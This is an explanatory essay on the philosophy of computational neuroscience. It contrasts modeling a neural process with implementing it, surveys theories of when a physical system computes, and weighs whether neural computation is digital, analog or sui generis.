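# Computational modeling versus computational implementation of neural processes on digital hardware

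## What is the difference between modeling a process and carrying it out?

Computational neuroscience studies nervous systems with mathematical models and computer programs. Some of these programs model a handful of cells, and a few now model an entire small brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, October 2024) presented a model of the fruit fly brain. The entire model ran on a laptop, according to the Berkeley press release *Researchers simulate an entire fly brain on a laptop* (Sanders, 2024).

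A laptop running a simulation of neurons calculates, moment by moment, which neurons would fire. Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that the laptop performs the same computation as the neurons, in silicon instead of cells. Others hold that it only produces a running description of what the neurons do, much as a forecasting program describes a storm. The disagreement bears on whether a machine could have a mind, since many theories of mind treat thinking as a kind of computation.

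A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It keeps charged atoms (ions) at different concentrations inside and outside its membrane, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. When it passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow through, and the voltage jumps and falls back within a few milliseconds. This pulse is called a spike, and a sequence of spikes is a spike train. A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size but vary in timing and frequency. Each spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it acts on other neurons, usually by releasing a chemical that slightly changes the receiving cell's voltage. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the human brain as a vast network of such cells, whose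 state also includes ion concentrations, receptor densities and other chemical detail. Nobody yet knows how much of that detail a faithful program would have to track.

### Three programs on one laptop

Suppose that a laptop holds a weather model, a program that reproduces an adding machine, and a model of spiking neurons.

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores numbers for the temperature, pressure and moisture in each box, and uses equations to calculate their values a few minutes later. After enough steps, the calculated rainfall over a town might reach 12 millimetres, but the laptop running the model stays dry.

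An adding-machine program simulates an old mechanical calculator with a row of numbered wheels, storing one digit for each wheel. To add 38 to 47, it moves the simulated units wheel eight places on from 7, past zero to 5. Because that wheel has passed zero, the program moves the tens wheel four places instead of three, from 4 to 8, and the display shows 85. No physical wheel has turned, but the program has actually added the numbers, and a shopkeeper could use it to total the day's bills. The program models the calculator's wheels and also does the job they were built to do.

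A neuron model stores a number for each cell's voltage. It raises or lowers that number as simulated signals arrive, and when the number crosses a threshold, it records a spike and passes the effect on to the connected cells. Whether the program carries out the neural process or only models it depends on whether neurons carry out a process that a laptop can also carry out, as it can carry out addition, and on whether this particular program does so. The absence of ions crossing a membrane does not settle the question, because a laptop can add without the turning wheels of a mechanical calculator. Accuracy does not settle it either, because a weather model that forecast rain perfectly would still leave the laptop dry.

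To model or simulate a process here means to use one system's states to represent the states of another. Irvine, in *Simulation in computational neuroscience*, adopts the philosopher Wendy Parker's definition of a simulation as a time-ordered sequence of states that represents another such sequence. The program calculates each state from the one before it. Scientists use this method because most systems of equations have no exact solution, meaning no formula that gives the state at any chosen time. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, points out that the resulting approximations vary in accuracy, and that how accurate one should be depends largely on what the investigators want from it.

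Implementing a computation means physically carrying it out. A laptop implements addition when it takes 47 and 38 and produces 85. Philosophers disagree about what a physical system must be like to implement a computation, though hardly anyone doubts that calculators do.

Emulation, a term from computer science, is more demanding than matching results. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, say that a simulation mimics outward results while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They also give a stricter version. Let a system have a state x(t), take inputs I, and produce outputs O(t), according to

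x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

Let a program have its own state X(t), with the rules

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t)).

The program simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each state of the program is paired with exactly one state of the system. A program that used the laptop's built-in arithmetic to add 47 and 38 would give the same answer as the adding machine, but it would have no state corresponding to the units wheel, so it would only simulate the machine. The wheel-by-wheel program emulates it. Both programs add, so a program can implement a function without emulating any particular device that computes it.

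Requiring a copy to match the original exactly is too strict for brains, because chaotic systems magnify tiny differences in their starting states and the copy soon drifts away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the copy's errors stay below the brain's own noise. The level of description also matters. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the computer's memory contents and processor steps but ignores the underlying electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom call the choice of relevant properties for brains a crucial issue and leave it open.

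*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. According to the report, an emulation matches the brain's outputs by "implementing" the same causal dynamics. Using that word means taking a side in the dispute about the neuron model. It is safer to call an emulation a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the relevant internal states and transitions, and to ask separately whether it implements anything that the brain implements.

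### What computation covers

Laptops perform only one kind of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a broader notion from Piccinini's work, generic computation, which is the processing of vehicles according to rules that depend on differences between the vehicles' parts. A vehicle is the physical state or signal on which the computation operates, such as a row of high and low voltages in a memory chip, the positions of an adding machine's wheels or, perhaps, a spike train.

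Digital computation uses strings of discrete symbols that the machine can distinguish unambiguously, and its rules depend on each symbol's place in the string. An adding machine treats 47 and 74 differently although they contain the same digits. On the older account, analog computation uses variables that can take any value within a range. For example, an electronic integrator produces an output voltage that is proportional to its input accumulated over time, and engineers used such circuits to solve differential equations. The philosopher Corey Maley instead calls a computation analog when the size of a physical quantity varies with the size of what it represents, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature.

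Serban (2015), in *The scope and limits of a mechanistic view of computational explanation*, reports Piccinini and Sonya Bahar's claim that neural computation is *sui generis*, a category of its own. If they are right, a laptop running a neuron model uses digital computation to track a different kind of computation, and it becomes much less obvious that the laptop also performs the neurons' computation.

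On Piccinini's account, all these kinds share medium independence, which means that the rules defining the process refer only to features that different physical media can share. The rule for carrying a ten concerns digits and positions, so beads, wheels and transistors can all implement it. Rain, by contrast, is falling water, and a process without the water is not rain, even if it reproduces the pattern of a storm exactly. Digestion likewise requires particular molecules to break apart. This is why the adding-machine program adds but the weather model produces no rain. The neuron model is harder to place because a spike is both a flow of ions and an event with a time and a destination, and people disagree about which of these the brain's work depends on.

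### Modeling a system and explaining it

The success of neuron models does not show that neurons compute something, though the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, distinguishes computational modeling from computational explanation. In computational modeling, the computing happens in the scientist's computer, which generates successive descriptions of the system. A scientist who gives a computational explanation claims that the system itself performs computations and behaves as it does because of them.

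Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software*, distinguishes executing a program from being modeled by one. A desktop computer can edit a document because it is executing a word-processing program. Cosmologists study galaxies with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each update their state according to the states of their neighbours, but it would be odd to conclude that a galaxy moves as it does because it is executing the cosmologist's grid. Piccinini also argues that any number of different automata, with larger or smaller cells and longer or shorter time steps, fit the same galaxy, so if fitting were enough, the galaxy would be running all of them at once. A computer processor, by contrast, runs one program at any given time, and an expert could retrieve that program and write it down instruction by instruction.

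Neuroscience includes both kinds of work. Irvine describes experiments in which the Blue Brain Project, an effort to simulate rodent brain tissue in fine biological detail, varied the calcium level and background voltage in a virtual slice of rat cortex. These changes affected how closely the simulated cells fired in step, and real slices in a dish behaved the same way. The simulation therefore succeeds as a model, whether or not cortex computes anything. Irvine also describes simulations of learning in which a program predicts a reward, compares the prediction with the reward it receives, and adjusts its estimates by the difference. The firing of certain dopamine-releasing neurons rises and falls with that difference. Researchers take this as a sign that the neurons are involved in the same computation, so their explanation is computational. They needed recordings from the neurons to support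 it, because a program that merely chose the same actions as the animal would have been much weaker evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that programs can simulate rocks, rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems, but it does not follow that any of these is a computing device. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) starts from the same contrast, asking why people say that laptops and nervous systems compute but seldom say so of stomachs or hurricanes. Shagrir appeals to representation to answer this, while Piccinini appeals to mechanism and function. For both, a good model of a system is not enough to show that the system computes.

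The warning concerns the system under study, but a similar one applies to the machine that runs the model. The laptop computes, because it is executing a program. But the fact that the program models neurons does not by itself show that the laptop computes what the neurons compute, if they compute anything.

People have often overlooked the difference between modeling and computing. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1951 that a suitable network of idealised neurons could realise anything that one can describe completely and unambiguously. This led easily to the view that everything, including the brain, is computational under some description. Piccinini criticises a related mistake that Jack Copeland named the Church–Turing fallacy. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can compute whatever a person could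 compute by following a step-by-step procedure. The thesis does not establish whether neurons follow any procedure. Sandberg and Bostrom base brain emulation on a stronger thesis about physical systems, from which they conclude that if brain activity is a function that brains physically compute, a Turing machine should be able to compute it too. Piccinini thinks that only empirical study of neural mechanisms can show whether brains compute.

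### Performing the brain's computation and having a mind

Computationalism is the view that cognition is computation, or that computation explains it. On this view, a person recognises a face because neurons carry out certain operations on signals from the eyes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that some theorists apply the view to cognition but not to emotion, and that "computation" in these debates can mean anything from information processing in general to digital computation specifically.

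Functionalism holds that the mind is the functional organization of the brain, or of any system with an equivalent organization. Piccinini illustrates function with Jerry Fodor's example of a camshaft in an engine. A camshaft has many causal properties, but the one that matters for explaining the engine is that it lifts the valves. Functionalists likewise define a state such as pain by its causes and effects.

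Philosophers often accept both computationalism and functionalism, and the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain combines them. Piccinini argues that either can be true without the other. A camshaft has a function but computes nothing, so a mind could be a functional organization without being a computational one. Conversely, neural computations could explain how people recognise faces and plan journeys even if having a mind requires something more than computation.

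Whether the laptop performs the brain's computation is a separate question from whether it thereby has a mind, and one can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. If human neurons follow medium-independent rules and a computer follows the same rules, the computer performs the brain's computation as literally as the laptop adds. The computer then has a mind if the right computation is enough for one, but it may not if a mind also requires living tissue or the brain's causal powers, which John Searle held no program could supply by itself.

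David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, also treats the two questions separately, although he argues that the answer to both is yes. He first asks what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, and then how computation relates to cognition. He argues that a cognitive system has a mind because of the same properties that make it implement certain computations. Someone could accept his entire account of implementation and still reject this further claim about minds.

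Researchers who write about brain emulation make the same separation. Sandberg and Bostrom define a brain emulator as software that models the states and dynamics of a brain in fairly fine detail. They reserve the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulator good enough to produce the "phenomenological effects" of a mind, which include conscious experience. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report. Showing that a machine does not perform the brain's computations would not prove that it lacks a mind either, since it might have one by some other means. It would, however, remove the most direct reason for expecting a mind, which is that the machine does what a brain does.

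## When does a physical system count as performing a computation?

A laptop running an addition program adds 38 to 47 and a rock beside it does not, but the difference is hard to state. Computer scientists define a computation abstractly, as a set of states with rules for passing from one to the next, while a laptop is a physical object with voltages and temperatures. A theory of implementation states how a physical object must relate to those states and rules to count as performing the computation.

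### The warming rock and Putnam's theorem

One of the earliest theories, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward in the 1960s, requires only a correspondence. It now goes by the name of the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a physical system S performs a computation C if two conditions hold:

(i) some mapping pairs physical states of S with the states of C;

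(ii) whenever C has a transition s1 → s2 and S is in a state paired with s1, S then goes into a state paired with s2.

A physical object can have far more states than an ordinary computation, so the mapping usually groups many physical states under one computational state. For instance, every voltage near the top of a memory cell's range might count as a 1. Neither condition limits how one may group the physical states.

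Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. A NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, goes through the sequence 0101 if it starts from 0 and its output feeds back into its input. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock goes through the same sequence as the gate, so on the simple mapping account it is computing 0101.

In 1988 Putnam proved that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. A finite-state automaton is an abstract device with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. The proof, which Shagrir sets out, assumes that electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary continuously and that the system never returns to exactly the same total state. For example, an automaton that runs through the states PQPQPQP can be mapped onto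 a rock between 12:00 and 12:06. The rock's total physical states at one-minute intervals, from p0 at 12:00 to p6 at 12:06, all differ. If we define state *a* as being in p0, p2, p4 or p6, and state *b* as being in p1, p3 or p5, the rock goes through *abababa*. Pairing *a* with P and *b* with Q completes the mapping. The same method works for an automaton with a thousand states, with a longer list of labels.

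The result is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock lacks the right inputs and outputs. But any system with the right input-output behavior still implements every automaton that shares that behavior. The shopkeeper's laptop would then be running both the wheel-by-wheel emulation and the program that uses built-in arithmetic, whichever one the shopkeeper had installed.

If Putnam's conclusion stands, a rock can find the prime factors of enormous numbers, using slow and fast methods at the same time. Both a laptop running a neuron model and the desk under it would perform the brain's computation. John Searle, who argued along similar lines, concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer's interpretation, so calling the brain a computer has no clear sense.

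*Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007) draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that engineers and neuroscientists use evidence to settle which computations a device performs, so the theorem refutes the assumption that any mapping is enough for a system to count as computing. Jack Copeland makes this plausible by pointing out that the labels are added afterward. To read a prime factor off a rock, somebody must first work out the factor and then label the rock to match, so that person has done all the computing.

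### Counterfactuals, causes and dispositions

Condition (ii) concerns only what actually happens. The counterfactual account also requires that if the system were in a state paired with s1, it would go into a state paired with s2. The rock fails this requirement because it would cool if it were at temperature T in the evening. The laptop meets it because, if the shopkeeper had typed 39, the program would have moved the units wheel nine places and displayed 86. The requirement also covers parts of the computation that are not used on a given day, whereas Putnam's labels fit only the one run he labelled.

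On the causal account, the first physical state must also cause the second. A film of an adding machine fails this test. The picture of a wheel at 8 reliably follows the picture of the wheel at 7, but the projector produces both pictures and neither causes the other. The dispositional account requires each transition to manifest a disposition of the system itself, as a glass manifests its fragility when it breaks. A bystander ready to carry the rock indoors at temperature T would change what would happen next, but not the rock's own dispositions. The rock fails on both accounts because the sun heats it. The laptop satisfies both because the voltages in its memory act through the processor to produce the next voltages, and its circuits are disposed to work that way.

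Even with these repairs, too many systems still count as computing, as David Chalmers found. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that runs reliably through a series of different states) and a dial (a part that can rest in any of several positions). Each dial position combined with the clock's states gives a dependable causal sequence, and there are enough of these sequences to label one as each possible run of any automaton without inputs. Many ordinary objects contain something like a clock and a dial. Chalmers responded by requiring separate physical parts for the separate parts of each computational state, an idea that matters most to his argument about minds. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that physical states grouped under one label must be physically similar.

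The usual objection to the causal account is that it still implies that everything computes something. Even a rock has some causal structure, so it implements some very simple automaton, perhaps one with a single state. Philosophers call this limited pancomputationalism, in contrast to the unlimited kind that Putnam's theorem supports. Chalmers accepts it and argues that it is harmless. A stomach implements some automaton, but it does not digest by virtue of implementing that automaton. This seems a fair answer, and Shagrir accepts it for digestion, but he gives a different example that is harder for Chalmers to answer.

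### Representation

Shagrir describes a network of simple units that solves a chess puzzle, placing *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* board so that none attacks another. Each square has a unit, units in the same row inhibit one another, and the network settles into a stable pattern that gives a solution. A spin glass, a magnetic system of interacting particles, can have the same pattern of interactions, and the same mathematics describes how it settles as it cools. Physicists took the mathematics of these networks from the study of magnets, but they describe only the network as computing.

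Since the network and the magnet share their causal structure, Shagrir concludes that only the network computes because its states represent positions of queens, while the magnet's represent nothing. This is the semantic account, which Jerry Fodor summed up in the slogan "no computation without representation". Shagrir's version also requires the relation between inputs and outputs to mirror a relation among the things represented, as the laptop's sums mirror the totals of real bills. On this account, the rock does not compute because its temperatures represent nothing, although Shagrir allows that any physical system could compute something if circumstances gave its states the right content.

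The argument depends heavily on what physicists happen to call computing. Chalmers could insist that the magnet computes too, as Shagrir admits. Critics also object that the mathematical theory of computation does not require meaning. It would be strange to deny that a machine computes when it sorts strings of nonsense letters into alphabetical order. Shagrir replies that the mathematical theory is a poor guide to which physical systems compute, and that an account should fit the sciences that study such systems, including neuroscience. This reply answers the objection from the mathematical theory better than it answers the example of the sorting machine. Frances Egan's version of the semantic account accommodates the machine more easily, because it requires only that the states represent mathematical objects, which could include positions in an order.

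### Mechanisms that have the function of computing

Piccinini's mechanistic account explains computation without appealing to representation. It starts from how engineers explain a calculator. They divide it into parts, identify each part's function, and show how the organised parts produce sums. On this account, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to process medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

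Medium independence requires more than being able to build a device in several ways. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, gives Piccinini's example of a mousetrap, which can use springs, a falling cage or a covered hole but must always act on a mouse. On this account, a part's function is what it regularly contributes to the goals of organisms, such as staying alive. Corey Maley denies that computation must be medium-independent, and Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Case Against Medium Independence*, denies that neural signalling is medium-independent.

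A rock does not qualify because it has no parts with functions. A laptop's parts do have functions, and the way they work gives a physical reason for grouping physical states together, which Putnam's labels lacked. As Piccinini describes it, a logic gate responds in the same way to all voltages close enough to a set value, and memory cells settle only on voltages that count as digits. The parts must also be synchronized. In an adding circuit, a carry that reaches the next column too late does not affect the result.

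The mechanistic account allows for mistakes. Suppose a damaged circuit loses the carry and the laptop shows 75 for 47 plus 38. On the causal account, the laptop still has a causal structure, so it is correctly computing some other function. On the mechanistic account, it has *miscomputed*, because it was supposed to add. This is an advantage of the mechanistic account, since engineers devote much of their effort to preventing such failures.

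Sabrina Haimovici poses a dilemma for the account. Mechanistic explanations normally improve as one adds physical detail. If an explanation of how the laptop adds includes the physics of its transistors, it no longer covers calculators made of wheels. If it leaves the physics out, it seems only to sketch a mechanism. Fuentes answers that a mechanism can have abstract parts. Engineers define a logic gate by its effect on digits and can build one in several technologies, so an explanation in terms of gates can be complete without further physics. This answer is convincing for laptops, where everyone agrees on the basic parts, but neuroscientists have no comparable list of parts for brains.

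Shagrir worries that a system's function almost entirely determines whether it counts as computing. One can describe even a stomach in medium-independent terms, so it fails to count only because following such a description is not its function. If he is right, whether neurons compute depends on what their activity is for.

### Robust mapping

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini return to mappings and tighten them. Their robust mapping account has three conditions:

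1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map onto that value.
2. If physical states p1 and p2 map onto computational states s1 and s2, then the physical transition p1 → p2 maps onto s1 → s2.
3. Every physical state that maps onto a computational state *s* carries as much information about the course of the computation as *s* does, and no more.

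Anderson and Piccinini's *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* calls the third condition physical-computational equivalence and treats it as central to the account. The rock fails this condition. If we know only that the gate is at 0, we know that 1 comes next, but not whether this is the first 0 or the second. If we know that the rock is at T+2, we know that it is the second. The temperature carries more information than the computational state does, which shows that the grouping was arbitrary. In a working memory cell, by contrast, a slightly high voltage and a slightly low one both count as 1, and knowing which it was adds nothing to what we know about the sum.

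The condition also rules out constructions that satisfy the added causal requirements. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that one argument for unlimited pancomputationalism, modelled on Chalmers's work, meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Anderson and Piccinini conclude that their account excludes limited pancomputationalism as well. They add a fourth condition, that an agent could use the system to compute, but only for what they call strong computational descriptions, so a machine too large for anyone to operate could still compute.

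André Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need a test for whether a physical system computes. In *Computation in Context* (2024), he argues that implementation would not be trivial even if every physical system implemented every computation. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, on The Brains Blog, he compares computing with counting. The same pile is fifty-two cards and one deck, but this doesn't make counting trivial, because anyone who asks for a count specifies what to count. Anderson and Piccinini reply that cards and decks are real divisions of the pile, while the labels Putnam assigns to a rock's states capture nothing about the rock's structure. They seem to be right about the rock, but the card analogy fits a laptop much better, since several descriptions of what a laptop computes can be true together.

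Danielle Williams's objection bears more directly on brains. She points out on The Brains Blog that Anderson and Piccinini's book applies robust mapping to artefacts but falls back on the mechanistic account for neurons. They answer that a mechanism cannot fulfil the function of performing a computation unless it also satisfies the robust mapping for that computation. This makes the two accounts consistent, but Anderson and Piccinini leave the task of finding a mapping for actual neurons to empirical work.

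| Account | Does the rock compute 0101? | Does the laptop add? | Does the rock compute anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes | Yes | Yes, every automaton without inputs or outputs |
| Counterfactual | No, in the evening it would cool | Yes | Yes, something very simple |
| Causal | No, the sun causes the changes | Yes | Yes, something very simple |
| Dispositional | No, it has no disposition to warm itself | Yes | Yes, something very simple |
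| Semantic | No, its temperatures represent nothing | Yes | Only if its states come to represent something |
| Mechanistic | No, it has no parts with functions | Yes | No |
| Robust mapping | No, its temperature carries too much information | Yes | No |

All the repaired accounts agree about 0101 and the laptop, so we can't use these cases to choose between them. Neurons might be a better test, because someone could be sure of their causal structure and still be unsure what their spikes represent or what their function is.

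### Several computations in one machine

While the adding-machine program moves its tens wheel from 4 to 8, the laptop performs computations at three levels. At the lowest level, transistors wired together as logic gates turn the pattern 0100 into 1000. Piccinini calls logic gates primitive computing components because explaining how a gate works requires physics rather than simpler computations. At the next level, machine code, the processor executes numbered instructions that fetch a 4 from memory, add 4 and store an 8. At the highest level, a simulated wheel turns four places. All three levels describe the same electrical activity.

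Alan Turing laid the basis for this in the 1930s, when he showed that a single universal machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes by following instructions that encode the other machine's behaviour. Programmers call the simulated device a virtual machine, meaning a machine whose parts and states exist as patterns in the memory and activity of another machine. The simulated tens wheel is part of a virtual machine. Its position affects what the program does next, and it can go wrong even when the hardware works. If the programmer forgets to include the carry, the adding machine wrongly shows 75, even though every gate works and the processor executes every instruction correctly.

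The programmer fixes the pairing between memory cells and wheel positions before anyone types a number, and the same pairing holds for every sum, so this case does not revive Putnam's argument. In *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, on The Brains Blog, Anderson and Piccinini explain such cases as "computational embedding", in which physical differences that matter to one computation may be irrelevant to another embedded in it. For example, the address at which the laptop stores the tens digit matters to the machine code but makes no difference to the adding machine. As long as each computation meets the equivalence condition, the laptop implements both.

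This is also consistent with the point that a processor runs one program at a time, since this program turns the simulated wheels. Engineers and programmers built each of the laptop's levels to work as it does, but nobody built a galaxy to follow the cosmologists' grids.

Shagrir draws a different conclusion from systems that implement several automata at once. He argues that causal structure cannot determine which of them is the system's computation, so content must determine it. We have little need to choose for the laptop, because it performs the computations at all three levels. The choice is more pressing for a brain, because nobody has a designer's plan showing which levels exist.

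A neuron model is also a virtual machine, one that simulates cells instead of wheels, so the laptop running it implements the model's rules. Whether living neurons also follow those rules depends on what kind of computation, if any, they perform.

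## Why might the brain's computation be neither digital nor analog?

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed the first modern computational theory of the brain, which treated it as digital. They argued that neurons are logic gates, mainly because a neuron either fires or does not, which looks like a choice between 1 and 0. As *The dilemma of the symbols* notes, they also assumed that all neurons change state together, at equal time steps. On these assumptions, a neuron that fires only when two spikes reach it in the same step is an AND gate, and one that needs only a single spike is an OR gate. With inhibition to supply NOT, a network of such neurons can carry out any operation of propositional logic.

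The theory influenced computer design as well as ideas about brains. According to Piccinini's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation in 1945 to describe the circuits of an electronic digital computer. But doubts about the theory came early. Turing wrote in 1950 that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". At a cybernetics conference that year, the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard argued that neural computation is more analog than digital. Pitts remarked in the discussion that people had defined digital and analog devices independently, so they were not opposites and there could be a third kind.

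Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, defend a third option. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Neural processes are computations in the generic sense.
2. Digital computation requires strings of digits.
3. Analog computation requires continuous signals.
4. Typical neural signals are spike trains. These consist of discrete events, but what matters about them is how often and exactly when the spikes occur, and both of these vary by degrees.
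5. So typical neural signals are neither strings of digits nor continuous signals.
6. So neural computation is neither digital nor analog, but *sui generis*.

### Whether neurons compute at all

Step 1 requires that neurons process vehicles, here patterns of spikes across many neurons, by medium-independent rules. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that neuroscientists already explain neurons by such rules. For example, a cell might add up its inputs, counting inhibitory ones as negative, and fire in proportion to the total, or not at all if the total is below zero. This rule relates the frequency of incoming spikes to that of outgoing ones without reference to ions or neurotransmitters, so a device made of something else could follow it.

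Some critics object that brains depend on chemical signals, which electronic computers lack, and that neurons are often active without any input. Piccinini, in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, replies that chemical diffusion can carry out a computation as well as electricity can, and that a computation may depend on internal states as well as inputs. These replies remove two objections but give no reason to think that neurons compute. The case for neural computation depends on whether frequency and timing capture what matters about neural signals. Chirimuuta, who denies that neural signalling is medium-independent, would reject step 1 of the argument.

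### One spike train read in three ways

Suppose a neuron fires 3, 11, 18, 36 and 44 milliseconds after a light comes on. McCulloch and Pitts's approach would divide time into equal slots and write 1 for a slot with a spike and 0 for one without. We could also count the spikes to get a rate, or keep their exact times. The table compares this spike train with another whose third spike comes two milliseconds earlier.

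| Reading | Spikes at 3, 11, 18, 36, 44 ms | Spikes at 3, 11, 16, 36, 44 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Bits, in ten 5 ms slots starting at 0 ms | 1011000110 | 1011000110 |
| Bits, in ten 5 ms slots starting at 2 ms | 1101001010 | 1110001010 |
| Rate over 50 ms | 100 spikes per second | 100 spikes per second |
| Times, as gaps between spikes | 8, 7, 18, 8 ms | 8, 5, 20, 8 ms |

With slots starting at 0 ms, the two trains give the same bits, yet a receiving cell could respond to them differently. Each spike's effect on the cell's voltage fades, so two spikes 5 ms apart can push the cell over its threshold when two spikes 7 ms apart would not. Starting the slots at 2 ms gives the two trains different bits, but it also changes the first train's bits, although nothing about the neuron has changed. Narrower slots would record the spike times more precisely, but somebody would still have to choose their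 width and starting point.

Maley (2017) explains in *Toward Analog Neural Computation* that a computer's clock determines the period in which a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1, and that the voltage's exact timing within that period makes no difference. Piccinini reports in *The Resilience of Computationalism* that mainstream studies have found no such periods in neural systems.

The brain's lack of a clock does not rule out digital computation. Piccinini concedes in the same paper that some digital devices have internal dynamics that do not divide into discrete steps. Engineers also build digital circuits without a central clock, in which each component signals to the next when its output is ready. These circuits still keep their digits in a definite order, which matters because order is part of Piccinini's definition of a digit. He defines a digit as a discrete state of one of finitely many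 types that the system can reliably distinguish, and requires that digits can form a string with a clear first member, second member and so on.

Spikes come fairly close to meeting the first half of this definition, but they fail the second. Spikes from two neurons can be more or less synchronous, and the degree of synchrony seems to matter for the neurons' function, so we cannot simply assign the spikes to the same place or different places in a string. Ion channels also open and close partly at random, and by chance a spike that reaches a synapse sometimes releases no neurotransmitter.

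There is also direct evidence that the rate and timing of spikes matter. Maley describes how the auditory system can locate a sound from small differences in the timing of signals from its different parts. In other systems, a neuron's firing rate corresponds to the strain on a muscle or the angle of a joint. Neuroscientists disagree about how much each kind of coding contributes, but a spike does not function as a digit in either kind.

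A digital code might still exist in longer patterns of spikes. In the 1990s some researchers looked for precisely repeating groups of three or four spikes, from which the brain could in principle have built such a code. According to Piccinini, the groups they found were statistical artifacts. In *Rate vs. timing (XVII) Analog vs. digital*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette raises a different difficulty for comparing spike patterns with the strings of digits that computer engineers call words. He points out that if a pattern merely stands for a number, the spikes only convey an underlying continuous value, and the comparison is not very interesting.

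Large groups of neurons might also form a digital code even if single neurons do not. Piccinini cites a 2020 model by Papadimitriou and colleagues in which groups of spiking neurons could, in principle, carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. But making physical states behave as digits requires extensive organization. Computer engineers place components precisely, synchronize them, and build control circuits so that the machine ignores every state that doesn't count as a digit. Piccinini finds no evidence of comparable organization in brains. There may be exceptions. For example, the brain of a person working through memorized instructions one at a time might approximate digital computation at a coarse level. The argument therefore shows at most that neural computation is not *typically* digital, which is all that Piccinini and Bahar's conclusion requires.

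### Why a firing rate is not a continuous variable

A neuron's membrane voltage varies smoothly, but that alone does not make the neuron an analog computer. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini points out that continuous variables also describe the weather, the planets and the circuits of a digital computer, all of which would be analog computers if continuous variation were enough. On the older account, an analog computer's *vehicles* must be continuous, like the voltage in an electronic integrator, which has a value at every instant.

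Unlike an analog signal, a neuron's firing rate over a short window does not vary continuously. Five spikes in 50 milliseconds make a rate of 100 per second and four make 80, but no number of spikes in that window gives 90. The rate is also undefined at a single instant, when the neuron is either firing or not. Averaging over many trials or neurons gives intermediate values, and a receiving cell does something similar when it combines thousands of inputs, but those inputs still reach it as separate spikes.

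The argument is less convincing about timing. The gap between two spikes could be 7 milliseconds, 7.3 or anything in between, and Maley counts both timing and frequency as continuous quantities. Piccinini and Bahar can answer that the signal is still a series of separate events. This seems right, but it makes a spike train look like a mixture of digital and analog, which one could reasonably call a hybrid instead of a third kind.

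Not all neural signals are spike trains. Some neurons transmit voltages that vary by degrees, and some pass current directly to their neighbours through channels called gap junctions. Maley also describes experiments on the cortex, cerebellum and hippocampus in which the shape of a spike changed its effect on the next cell, with wider spikes generally having larger effects. This is a problem for the digital view, but it also complicates Piccinini and Bahar's account, because it means that spikes are not always interchangeable units. Piccinini's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* allows for this by describing neural signals as consisting "primarily of (mostly) all-or-none spikes".

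### Whether "analog" needs a better definition

Maley agrees that brains are not digital computers but rejects step 3. Under Maley's definition of analog, the representing quantity, such as the height of mercury in a thermometer, can vary in steps or smoothly. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022) gives the example of a noctuid moth escaping from a bat. The louder the bat's call, the more frequently certain neurons in the moth fire, and the moth's nervous system uses this frequency to choose between manoeuvres. The frequency represents loudness by varying with it, so the computation is analog even though the signal consists of separate spikes.

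Maley also complains that Piccinini and Bahar's broad notion of computation is somewhat ad hoc, since it adds only neural and mental computation. Maley thinks it would be better to extend computation to cover analog computers, which were once the dominant kind. This criticism seems too strong. Piccinini's *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* points out that computer scientists now study quantum computation and other unconventional kinds, so a category broader than digital and analog would be useful even without an interest in brains.

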